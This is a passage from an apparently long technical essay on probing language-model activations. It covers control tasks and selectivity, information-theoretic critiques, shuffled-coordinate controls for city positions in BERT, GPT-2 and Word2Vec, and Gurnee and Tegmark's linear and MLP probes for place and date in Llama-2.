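| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The control score depends on the network as well as on the probe's capacity. The MLP's control score is 24 points lower on the random network than on the trained one, and the prefix's falls almost to 6.6, the score from always guessing the most common tag. The prefix is the worst of the three probes by selectivity on trained GPT-2, at 19.8, but the best by its failure on a random network, which Li and colleagues take as the better sign that a method learns little by itself.

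Hewitt and Liang had found the opposite, with a higher control score on their untrained network than on trained ELMo. This was probably because they kept ELMo's trained word vectors underneath the random layers, so word identity stayed easy to read, whereas Li and colleagues randomised everything.

Hewitt and Liang partly anticipate the objection, since they describe a probe's result as depending on both the probe and its materials. Selectivity is a property of a probe and a set of activations together. It is a sound basis for comparing two probes on the same activations, such as a linear probe and an MLP. When two layers or two language models are compared, a difference in selectivity can come from how easily a probe can identify the words from the activations.

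### The argument for the most accurate probe

A more basic objection is that researchers shouldn't restrain probes at all. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from the idea that probing estimates mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation *R* reduces uncertainty about the label *T*. They write *H*(*T*) for the uncertainty beforehand and *H*(*T* | *R*) for what remains. No probe can do better than the uncertainty that really remains, so the average loss *H_q*(*T* | *R*) of any probe *q* (its cross-entropy, measured in bits) is at least that large:

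$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, apart from errors due to a finite test set, and the probe with the smallest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, a weak probe just gives a worse estimate, and asking whether the activation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task poses a false choice.

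Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. The best possible "probe" for it is a lookup table with no weights, which returns the stored tag for a known word and the most common tag for a new one. If 3% of test words were new and the most common tag covered 13% of words, the table would score 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or about 97%. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, and they ask why anyone would want that, since learning words is largely memorisation. But a person learning words is comparable to the language model, whereas selectivity penalises what the probe memorises from the researcher's labels.

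"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" proposes control functions in place of control tasks. A control function leaves the labels alone and degrades the input, for example by replacing each activation with a static embedding of the same word, which removes the influence of the sentence. The gain is the information about the labels in the activation minus the information in the degraded version. The paper estimates it for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. English part-of-speech tags carry 3.61 bits of uncertainty. Probes on BERT left 0.23 bits of it and probes on fastText, a set of static embeddings, left 0.39, so the gain was 0.16 bits. BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It beat fastText on dependency labels in all eleven, by at most 12% of the total uncertainty.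 Some of the estimated gains were negative, which shows that even the best probes fell short of the ideal, because the true gain cannot be negative.

Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove a theorem that weakens this position. If a language model gives every sentence a different set of activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, since one could in principle recover the sentence from them. We would therefore learn about English from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. The same applies to places. Anyone with an atlas can find a latitude from the name "Osaka", so any activation that identifies the name contains the latitude in this sense. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that research should study how easily a probe can extract a property, though they don't define ease of extraction. Their proposal is close to what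 Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure, and description-length methods later measured ease of extraction in bits.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original question within the same framework. They split the probe's loss into three parts:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The last term is the distance between the probe's predictions *q* and the best predictions *p* that the activation allows. The loss can be low because the activation is informative or because the probe has come close to *p*, and these are different explanations. They then argue that control tasks and control functions have almost the same error when used to estimate *I*(*T*;*R*).

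Belinkov reports this as near-equivalence in theory and in practice, which overstates the evidence for both. The derivation assumes that control labels are independent of the activations. But once each word type has its random tag, the tag is a fixed function of the word, and the word can be identified from the activation. If labels and activations were independent, no probe could do better than guessing, yet Hewitt and Liang's probes easily did. The practical evidence comes from ranking more than 10,000 probe configurations by each criterion. The rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlated no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. All of these correlations are low, which suggests that the choice of criterion matters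 a good deal.

### Control tasks in 2026

Reporting control tasks is now standard advice. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it first in its list of standards for probing research. Some researchers use selectivity as a test that a probe must pass. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies vectors that make a language model perform a task, such as naming an object's colour, and trains MLP probes to read the task's answer. On six models the colour probe looked successful, but the control matched or beat it. On one Llama model the correct colour was among the probe's top ten guesses 82.4% of the time, against 88.2% for the control. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could get the correct one into its top ten by ranking colours above all other words.

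Low selectivity is harder to interpret than high selectivity. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, reports selectivity above 25 points at the position where the model produces its answer and below 10 at another position. It takes the low figure as evidence that the second position has no answer-specific structure. Barez and colleagues more safely conclude only that, when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe exploited spurious features. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) omits the control. It probes for character counts on data designed so that a word's identity does not predict the label, and argues that this design removes the problem the control was meant to detect.

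The construction of control tasks has also changed. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, without mentioning word types. Taken literally, this gives each input its own random label, which is the pure-noise case again. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way task in this way on 13 language models. Probes that had scored between 0.69 and 0.91 on the real labels averaged 0.332, which is chance. A result like that rules out some errors, such as test items leaking into the training set, but it doesn't measure capacity, because a probe of any size would score at chance on new inputs. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffled training labels only to check that labels and activations are connected, and adds a separate probe on short character sequences from the text to see how well spelling alone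 predicts the labels.

Other designs shuffle labels but preserve some of their structure. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies networks that process sequences step by step, with a label at every step. One example task is keeping track of nested brackets. The control gives each sequence all the labels from another sequence, in their original order, so the labels still depend on position. Control probes scored what position alone would predict, which was 0.24 on the bracket task, while real probes reached 1.00.

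Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared a control in the style of Hewitt and Liang with one that shuffles within groups. They asked language models to reason step by step, took an activation from each point in the reasoning, and inserted it into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately. They then trained a linear probe to predict from the activation whether that run would give the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only the activation's position in the reasoning.

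Their first control gives all activations at the same position one random label. Position takes the place of word type, and a probe can again learn the labels because test questions have the same positions as training questions. Their other control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's true success rate but removes the link between labels and particular activations. They score probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance level. The figures are averages over 25 tasks.

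| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Real labels shuffled within position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The right-hand column shows that a probe gains little from the success rate at each position. Selectivity against that control was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task. The middle column shows how well the probe can memorise arbitrary labels for positions, which is the capacity question Hewitt and Liang asked.

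A within-group shuffle controls only for the grouping the researcher chose. Mehrafarin and Konstas mix activations from different questions, so their shuffle also removes the link between the labels and how easy each question is. A probe that recognised easy questions would beat this control without detecting anything about the individual step. Shuffling the labels within each question would test whether the probe relies on question difficulty.

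## Shuffled cities: a control task for coordinates in BERT, GPT-2 and Word2Vec

In 2021, two years before the Llama-2 maps, Liétard and colleagues applied the control task, previously used for grammar, to geography. They trained probes on the positions of some cities, tested them on others, and compared the errors with those of probes trained on shuffled positions. The shuffle resembles Hewitt and Liang's random tags, but each city occurs only once in the data, which changes what the control can measure.

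### The experiment

The 3,527 cities came from a public database and had at least 100,000 inhabitants. A second dataset listed 249 countries and territories, each located at its geometric centre. Liétard and colleagues put every name into three short sentences ("He lives in X", "She moved to X" and "I come from X") and ran them through GPT-2 and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They averaged the activations over the last four layers and, for names with several tokens, over those tokens. For comparison, they fitted the same probes to Word2Vec's static word embeddings, which have 300 entries per word.

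The linear probe was a Lasso regression, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to zero. The other probe was an MLP with one hidden layer of 100 units. With a 768-entry activation as input, it has about 77,000 weights, or 27 per training city. Both probes trained on a random 80% of the cities, and their score was the mean distance in kilometres between predicted and true positions for the remaining 20%.

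For the control, Liétard and colleagues dealt the coordinates out again at random, so that Paris might receive the position of Osaka, and trained the same kind of probe on the result. They did this ten times and averaged the errors. Because the scores are errors and not accuracies, they replaced selectivity with a ratio, the probe error reduction (PER):

$$\mathrm{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

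The MLP on Word2Vec had a mean error of 2,612 km with real coordinates and 7,825 km with shuffled ones, so its PER is 1 − 2,612/7,825, or 0.666. A perfect probe would score 1, and a probe whose error is the same with real and shuffled coordinates would score 0. The table gives the mean errors for cities in kilometres.

| Vectors | Lasso, real | Lasso, shuffled | Lasso PER | MLP, real | MLP, shuffled | MLP PER |
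|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 | 6,870 | 0.498 | 2,612 | 7,825 | 0.666 |
| BERT | 3,780 | 6,920 | 0.454 | 4,195 | 8,057 | 0.479 |
| BERT-large | 3,077 | 6,911 | 0.555 | 3,315 | 7,997 | 0.585 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 7,070 | 0.364 | 4,613 | 8,011 | 0.424 |
| RoBERTa | 4,148 | 6,894 | 0.398 | 4,278 | 8,007 | 0.466 |
| RoBERTa-large | 3,686 | 6,903 | 0.466 | 3,876 | 8,029 | 0.517 |

These maps are poor, with errors of roughly 2,500 to 5,000 km that usually put a city on the right continent but not much closer. Results for countries were similar, with a PER between 0.35 and 0.58.

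Liétard and colleagues also ran two tests of local relations. In the first, an MLP given the vectors of two countries had to decide whether they share a border. It was right 81% to 87% of the time, against about 50% with shuffled labels. The second test compared vectors without a probe, using cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles). In Word2Vec, cities in the same country had an average similarity of 0.51 and cities in different countries 0.24. In GPT-2 the figures were 0.90 and 0.89. Vectors from the same country were closer together in all six cases, but the difference was small in the language models because nearly all vectors pointed in similar directions.

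Errors of this size led Liétard and colleagues to call the models' geographic information limited. They based their suggestion about higher-order co-occurrence on the larger BERT and RoBERTa models, which gave better coordinate predictions than the smaller versions. They also concluded that contextual models do not do significantly better than Word2Vec. Barenholtz cites the study for this last result, as the closest precedent for his own comparison with static embeddings. But the comparison between BERT and Word2Vec is uneven, because Word2Vec was trained on more than 100 billion words of news and BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia.

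Barenholtz also reports that Gurnee and Tegmark criticised the study as limited to small models and a few hundred cities. The study's models were small by 2023 standards, but its paper lists 3,527 cities.

### A position stored for Paris does not help with Lyon

A probe trained on the shuffled data can learn to place Paris at Osaka's coordinates, but that doesn't help it predict the random position assigned to Lyon, a held-out city. Neither a linear probe nor an MLP with a billion weights would do better on Lyon than a constant guess.

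For this reason, the shuffled-label scores in *Knowing Before Answering* varied only between 0.326 and 0.341 across language models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters.

A probe's capacity shows in its training score, which Liétard and colleagues don't report for their shuffled probes. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) report both scores in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*. They study models that process images as well as text, and they trained linear probes to read from the last token's activation whether one object was to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another. Each probe had 800 training examples. With shuffled labels, the probes got 99.1% of their training examples right and 24.5% of examples from new scenes, where chance is 25%. With real labels, they got 99.8% right on the new scenes. So these probes could memorise practically any labelling of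 800 examples, which we could not have known from the control score on new scenes alone. Ma and colleagues rightly conclude that memorised labels cannot explain the 99.8%, but the guarantee comes from keeping the training and test scenes separate.

Subtracting the control achieves little if the control is always at chance. By the earlier noise calculation, a well-tuned ridge probe on shuffled coordinates has an R² of about 0 on new cities, so selectivity is just the R² of the real probe. The ratio, PER, also equals R² when computed from squared errors, because a shuffled probe that predicts the average position for every city has a squared error equal to the variance of the coordinates.

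### A worse control makes a better score

But the shuffled probe can do worse than a constant guess, which raises PER. When the labels are noise, an unpenalised linear probe with 768 weights and 2,820 training cities has an expected R² of about −0.37 on new cities, so its squared error is about 1.37 times the labels' variance. If a probe on the real coordinates did no better than guessing the average, its PER would be 1 − 1/1.37, or 0.27, which looks like modest success.

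The ratio still has an advantage. In that idealised setting, overfitting inflates the real probe's error by the same factor of 1.37, and the division cancels it. PER then estimates the R² that the best possible weights would reach, which is arguably closer to what a researcher wants to know about the activations than the accuracy of one overfitted probe. But the two errors grow by the same factor only under certain conditions, such as unpenalised least squares with independent entries, and there is no reason to expect this from an MLP or from a Lasso with a fixed penalty.

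For cities, the MLP made larger errors than the Lasso on real coordinates in all five language models, yet had a higher PER. On BERT, the MLP had an error of 4,195 km and a PER of 0.479, compared with 3,780 km and 0.454 for the Lasso. The MLP's PER was higher because its errors on the shuffled data were about 1,000 km larger than the Lasso's. Liétard and colleagues noticed that the MLP had a slightly higher PER, though the two probes made similar errors.

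Scoring both probes against the same baseline removes the distortion. The smallest shuffled error in the table, 6,870 km, can serve as that baseline because it is probably close to the error of always guessing one fixed point. The MLP's score on BERT then falls to 0.389, below the Lasso's 0.450, and the Lasso also scores higher on the other four language models. The MLP keeps its lead only on Word2Vec, by 0.620 to 0.498. Some of that lead may come from the Lasso's penalty, which Liétard and colleagues fixed in advance. A fixed penalty constrains the Lasso more when vectors have small entries, because they need larger weights to produce the same prediction.

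In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) probe agents, rather than language models, that learn to predict the effects of their own actions in simple simulations, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They express each probe's error as a percentage of the error of one shuffled control shared by all the systems, so that no system looks better because its control is noisier. Errors were mostly 0% to 7% of the control's for positions and 3% to 22% for velocities.

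In Liétard and colleagues' data, the distortion is largest for predictions of country populations. The table gives the Lasso's squared errors, with populations in millions, and adds a column that divides each real error by the smallest shuffled error.

| Vectors | Real populations | Shuffled populations | PER | PER against 17,810 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 22,112 | 17,810 | −0.242 | −0.24 |
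| BERT | 26,583 | 30,063 | 0.116 | −0.49 |
| BERT-large | 22,559 | 31,174 | 0.276 | −0.27 |
| GPT-2 | 32,130 | 51,171 | 0.372 | −0.80 |
| RoBERTa | 26,375 | 28,592 | 0.078 | −0.48 |
| RoBERTa-large | 22,927 | 25,923 | 0.116 | −0.29 |

GPT-2 has the largest error of the six and the highest PER, while Word2Vec has the smallest error and the lowest PER. Liétard and colleagues attribute GPT-2's high PER to its high control error.

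The problem affects more than one outlier. A probe trained on shuffled populations cannot, on average, beat a constant guess, so the constant guess must have an error of about 17,810 or less, assuming that the Word2Vec runs covered the same countries as the others. Every Lasso probe on the real populations had a larger error than that, yet five of the six have a positive PER.

The MLP's errors on the real populations ran from 12,142 to 17,166, and its published PER from 0.51 to 0.63. Measured against 17,810, the same errors would give a PER between 0.04 and 0.32. These figures are also sensitive to single large errors, since missing one country's population by a billion adds about 4,000 to an average over 249 countries. Liétard and colleagues took the MLP's advantage as a sign that population, as a single number, is easier to learn than a position. But much of the PER they based this on comes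 from large control errors.

### What a full shuffle can catch

A full shuffle is still worth running because it can expose mistakes in the procedure. Suppose a researcher fits probes to 32 layers, keeps the layer with the best score on the test cities and reports that score. If the researcher repeats this search on shuffled coordinates, the best layer's score will also tend to be better than a typical layer's. A probe accidentally trained on the test cities would do well on shuffled coordinates too.

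Duplicates are harder to catch, because the control reveals a city that appears on both sides of the split only when both copies receive the same shuffled position. Liétard and colleagues do not say whether a city's three sentences became three separate rows. If they did, a random split would have put most cities on both sides, and shuffling row by row would have hidden the overlap. The probes' large errors on real coordinates suggest that they gained little from any such copies.

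Shuffling also shows whether a score could be luck, which matters most for small datasets. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applied it to probes that diagnose dementia from recordings of brain activity. A probe that separated patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people scored 0.860, while 100 probes on shuffled diagnoses averaged 0.507 and none matched it. Another probe, which separated Alzheimer's from frontotemporal dementia, scored 0.670, but luck could explain that score because nine of the 100 probes on shuffled diagnoses did at least as well.

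The number of shuffles limits how strong this evidence can be. If the labels were unrelated to the model's representations, the real score would be equally likely to take any rank among the real and shuffled scores. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probes a small Pythia model for word categories, uses 20 shuffles, so a real score that beats them all has a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. With ten shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, or 0.09. This limit hardly matters for Liétard and colleagues' city results, because the real and shuffled errors are thousands of kilometres apart.

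### What a full shuffle destroys

Shuffling the cities one by one also breaks up the countries, so this control cannot reveal a map that the probe has imposed. Barenholtz's country oracle reaches an R² of 0.96 on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places, and its selectivity against a full shuffle would also be about 0.96.

The same goes for information in the names. A shuffle sets the baseline R² at zero, but Garg (2026) estimates in *How High Is 0.6?* that spelling alone gives an R² of 0.61 on the same world places.

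A shuffled-label control can lead to too strong a conclusion. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) trained probes to tell short-term from long-term choices, which are preferences rather than dates. Probes trained on real labels scored between about 80% and 99.2%, depending on the layer, while ten probes per layer trained on shuffled labels scored near 50% at every layer. The paper concludes that the signal is a learned property of the temporal concept. But in one of its two datasets, the two kinds of choice use different words and already separate visibly at layer 0, before the model has processed the sentence, so a probe that detected only those words would pass the same control.

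*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to shuffling dates. It builds a time axis from a few early and a few late texts, without fitting a probe, and as a control it assigns texts to the two groups at random. Barenholtz shuffles the inputs rather than the labels. He removes from the activations whatever static word vectors can predict, which sharply lowers the scores for coordinates and years of death. When he repeats this with vectors that belong to the wrong places or people, the scores hardly change.

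A more demanding control would shuffle coordinates only within each country, as Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled labels within each position. Tokyo and Osaka could swap coordinates, but both would stay in Japan. A probe that used only each place's country would score about as well on these labels as on the real ones. For Gurnee and Tegmark's world places, it could reach an R² of about 0.96, so information about where a place lies within its country could add at most about 0.04.

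## Reading places and dates from Llama-2: linear probes, MLP probes and fewer dimensions

Liétard and colleagues' probes missed cities by thousands of kilometres on average. Two years later, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted similar linear probes to much larger language models and reached an R² of about 0.9 on places worldwide. They presented the study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. They did not run a shuffled control, which would have scored about zero on held-out places anyway. Their evidence on memorisation comes from comparing the linear probe with a much more flexible one, and from refitting the linear probe with at most a hundredth of the weights.

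### Six lists of names

| Dataset | Names | What it lists | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | Cities, natural features and structures | Latitude, longitude |
| United States | 29,997 | Cities, counties, postcodes, colleges, landmarks | Latitude, longitude |
| New York City | 19,838 | Schools, churches, bridges, public housing | Latitude, longitude |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | People who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD | Year of death |
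| Art and entertainment | 31,321 | Songs, films and books, 1950 to 2020 | Release date |
| Headlines | 28,389 | New York Times headlines, 2010 to 2020 | Publication date |

The filters favour well-known names. Gurnee and Tegmark kept a place in the world list only if its English Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, a proxy for whether a language model should know it. For historical figures, they kept the 350 most famous people who died in each decade, judging fame roughly by the identifier numbers in Wikidata, a public database. They took headlines only from the first ten printed pages and five news desks, and dropped any with a question mark, to avoid headlines that describe no datable event.

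They ran the names through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion. They fitted a separate ridge probe to the last-token activations at each layer of each model. Besides R², they report Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the predictions with the true order. They also report what they call proximity error. For each place, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own predicted position is. A 500 km miss raises proximity error more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia, because more predictions fall nearby.

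In general, R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models scored higher. Probe size can't explain all of the differences between models. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2-7B both have activations with 4,096 entries, so their probes have the same number of weights, yet the Pythia models scored much lower. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the cause is the amount of training text, about 300 billion tokens for Pythia and 2 trillion for Llama-2.

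The words before a name usually made little difference to the probe scores. Asking for the latitude and longitude, or mentioning that a place is in New York, barely changed the scores on Llama-2-70B, so the information is there even without a prompt for it. Putting ten random tokens before each name lowered the scores surprisingly far, and writing the names in capitals lowered them less. Headlines scored better when the researchers added a full stop and used the activation at that token.

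### A weighted sum against a million weights

The MLP probe has about 2.1 million weights on Llama-2-70B, twice as many as on Llama-2-7B. The table gives the held-out R² of both kinds of probe at 60% of each model's depth, which is layer 19 of 32 in the smallest.

| Dataset | 7B linear | 7B MLP | 13B linear | 13B MLP | 70B linear | 70B MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
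| United States | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.237 | 0.230 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Art and entertainment | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.806 | 0.808 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.645 | 0.656 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The MLP scored higher than the linear probe in nine of the 18 pairs, by at most 0.020, and lower in the other nine, by up to 0.097. Gurnee and Tegmark call this strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, "or at the very least" that a weighted sum can decode them.

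The argument is that an MLP probe would do much better than a linear one if the activations encoded the coordinates nonlinearly. Suppose two entries of the activation held the cosine and sine of a place's longitude θ. For places spread evenly around the globe, the best weighted sum is 2 sin θ (with θ in radians), and its R² is only 0.61, whereas an MLP could recover the angle almost exactly. No gap in the table is that large. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* applies the same reasoning to networks that simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong, and takes a marginally higher R² from MLP probes as confirmation that the representations are approximately linear.

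But the MLP may be overfitting. It can copy any linear probe, because two hidden units can compute ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(−*z*), which equals *z*. With ideal training it would never score lower than the linear probe, so its lower scores come from fitting more weights to a limited number of names. If four-fifths of the headlines are used for training, the MLP on Llama-2-7B has about 46 weights per training headline. Overfitting that lowers the score by 0.097 could also hide a real gain from nonlinearly encoded information.

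With all three models, the MLP beat the linear probe on the largest dataset, world places, and did worse on the smallest, New York City. That pattern fits this explanation, but it is only suggestive because the datasets differ in more than size. Gurnee and Tegmark tried one width of MLP and do not report its training scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. The gains in R² on world places are small but not trivial, because R² was already so high. On Llama-2-70B, the MLP cut the unexplained variance from 0.089 to 0.074, or 17%.

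A linear probe and an MLP would also score nearly the same if the model represented only which country each place is in. The linear probe can compute coordinates as a weighted sum of country memberships, so the MLP would have nothing to gain. Even with a perfectly fitted MLP, then, comparing the two could not show whether the map is in the activations or imposed by the probe.

### What else a weighted sum can read

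Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, went back to the artworks and United States places and stopped treating latitude, longitude or the year as the only possible target. His method learns the target along with the weights. For a place or date *z* with activation *x*, it chooses a function *f*, a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* to minimise

$$\sum_i \left( f(z_i) - w^\top x_i - b \right)^2 + \lambda_w \lVert w \rVert^2 + \lambda_f J(f)$$

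where *J* penalises functions that bend sharply and *f* must have mean 0 and variance 1, so that it can't shrink to a constant. The result is the function of position or time that a linear probe can predict best. Repeating the procedure, with each new function uncorrelated with the earlier ones, gives a ranked list.

Modell fitted this to layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, training on half of 29,503 artworks and half of 17,381 places. The most predictable function of date was nearly the year itself, and the most predictable function of place had a higher held-out R² than either latitude or longitude. He then rotated the top 32 place functions so that each was close to zero over as much of the map as possible, and many picked out a single state. The top five date functions separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s in the same way.

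So a weighted sum of these activations can give many functions of position, including latitude and whether a place is in a particular state. Modell takes the activations to lie on a curved sheet that follows the map while bending through many dimensions. But the penalty favours smooth functions, so some of the sheet's smoothness may come from the method. A linear probe could also read both state and latitude from a model that had a separate feature for each state.

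### Refitting with far fewer weights

Gurnee and Tegmark's other check reduces the probe's capacity. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Keeping only the top *k* components replaces the thousands of entries in each activation vector with *k* numbers, so the probe has only *k* weights for each coordinate. They refitted the probes for a range of *k*, reducing the number of weights to as little as a hundredth to a thousandth of the original.

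Principal component analysis chooses its components without using labels. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) contrasts it with partial least squares, which picks the directions that vary most closely with the labels. With partial least squares, geographic labels could therefore influence the reduction before anyone fits a probe.

Small probes can memorise very little. With 31,700 training places, an unpenalised probe on 80 components would explain 0.25% of the variance of random coordinates, and one on 300 components 0.9%. When Barenholtz reran Llama-2-7B with 300 components, R² on world places fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude and to 0.87 for longitude. The probe therefore can't owe its score to storing the positions of thousands of individual places. It could still be storing a position for each country, because 300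 weights are enough to give every country its own latitude.

With a dozen components there are too few directions for that. Suppose 200 countries had equally many places and each had its own direction of equal strength, at right angles to the rest. No country direction would stand out, so the top components would be an arbitrary selection from the 199 dimensions that separate the countries. On average, *k* of them would capture a share *k*/199 of the variation in the countries' coordinates:

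| Components kept | Expected R² | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 199 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The table scores only the countries' average positions, and its right-hand column is the square root of the middle one. If a probe on a dozen components did much better than 0.25, equal and separate country features could not explain the result, which would be some evidence that the probe had not imposed the map.

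### Why rank correlation rises first

Gurnee and Tegmark found that the rank correlation rose much faster than R² as they added components. They inferred that the model represents space and time explicitly, since these features must vary enough to be among the top dozen components. If they are right, the probe needs the further weights to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees and years.

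Some of this gap comes from how the two measures are calculated. For a least-squares probe tested on similar data, R² is roughly the square of the correlation between predictions and true values. If both are normally distributed, an R² of 0.10 goes with a rank correlation of about 0.30, and an R² of 0.25 with 0.48. The rank correlation would rise faster than R² even if the probe were only reading a straight latitude axis through noise. Only a gap larger than this would be evidence of a separate coordinate system.

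The conversion shouldn't take many weights either. If one direction in the activations varied linearly with latitude, the probe would need only one weight and one constant to turn it into degrees. Extra components would help if the axis were bent, which fits Modell's curved sheets, or if the top components captured only part of it. Adding components also reduces noise in the predictions, whatever the shape of the model's coordinates.

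Broad regional features are another possible explanation. Many places share a continent or a language, so these features vary a lot across the dataset and should appear among the early components. Barenholtz found that country membership accounts for a fifth to a quarter of the variance in the activations of place names. Four components are enough to tell five continents apart. Based on his counts of places per continent and rough midpoints for each, always guessing the midpoint of the right continent would give an R² of about 0.9 for longitude and 0.7 for latitude. A model that only sorted places into continents could therefore score well with a few components, and sorting by country would add the rest of the score as more components were included.

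However, not all of the top few components encode geography. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the first several grouped names by entity type, and they give this as the reason a probe needs more than a few components.

### Position from co-occurrence

Even if the leading components do have a geographic layout, word association could have produced it. Take three towns along a road. Count how often each pair of names occurs together, and suppose that neighbours score 0.5, the two end towns 0.25, and each town 1 with itself:

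$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The strongest pattern in this table (its leading eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1.84) gives all three towns similar values of 1, 1.19 and 1. The next, with eigenvalue 0.75, is 1, 0, −1, which puts the towns in their order along the road. This order comes from co-occurrence falling with distance, without anyone supplying coordinates.

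*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) does the same for US states. It assumes that the co-occurrence of two states falls exponentially with the distance *d* between them, as 10 exp(−*d*/20) with *d* in degrees. The leading patterns that result resemble maps. The paper compares them with patterns from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, but leaves out Gemma's strongest pattern, which responds to states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia.

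This weakens the case that the probe imposed the layout, because position can be among the top components before anyone trains a probe.

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model uses something between a map and a list of memberships, which they call a "discretized hierarchical mesh". The model would have reference points at several scales, from continents perhaps down to neighbourhoods, and represent each place as a weighted combination of the nearest ones. The representation of a town halfway between two reference points would then combine both, so the activations would show which points are neighbours. The latitude and longitude of the reference points could still come entirely from the probe's training labels.

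## Holding out whole countries: can a probe draw a map from country labels?

Gurnee and Tegmark expect Llama-2 to have a nearly separate feature for membership of each country, and a probe needs only those features to impose a map. A calculation with three countries is enough to show this, for both the real map and a false one.

### Three countries, two maps

Suppose each city's activation has only three entries, each 1 or 0, showing whether the city is in Japan, Brazil or France. Every Japanese city has the activation (1, 0, 0). If the training data contain two cities from each country, *AᵀA* has 2s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and each row of *AᵀY* is the sum of the coordinates of one country's cities. The least-squares weights are therefore the average position of each country's two cities.

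| Country | Training cities (latitude, longitude) | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Tokyo (36, 140), Fukuoka (34, 130) | 35, 135 |
| Brazil | São Paulo (−24, −47), Manaus (−3, −60) | −13.5, −53.5 |
| France | Paris (49, 2), Marseille (43, 5) | 46, 3.5 |

We then move the centre of Japan to 30° south, 20° east, in South Africa, that of Brazil to 60° north, 100° east, in Siberia, and that of France to 10° north, 70° west, in Venezuela. Each city keeps its offset in degrees from the centre of its country, so Tokyo is still north-east of Fukuoka. A new probe fitted to these labels has the false centres as its weights. The next table shows both probes' scores on cities that neither saw in training.

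| New city | True position | Prediction | False position | Prediction | Miss on both maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagoya | 35, 137 | 35, 135 | −30, 22 | −30, 20 | 0, 2 |
| Brasília | −16, −48 | −13.5, −53.5 | 57.5, 105.5 | 60, 100 | 2.5, 5.5 |
| Lyon | 46, 5 | 46, 3.5 | 10, −68.5 | 10, −70 | 0, 1.5 |

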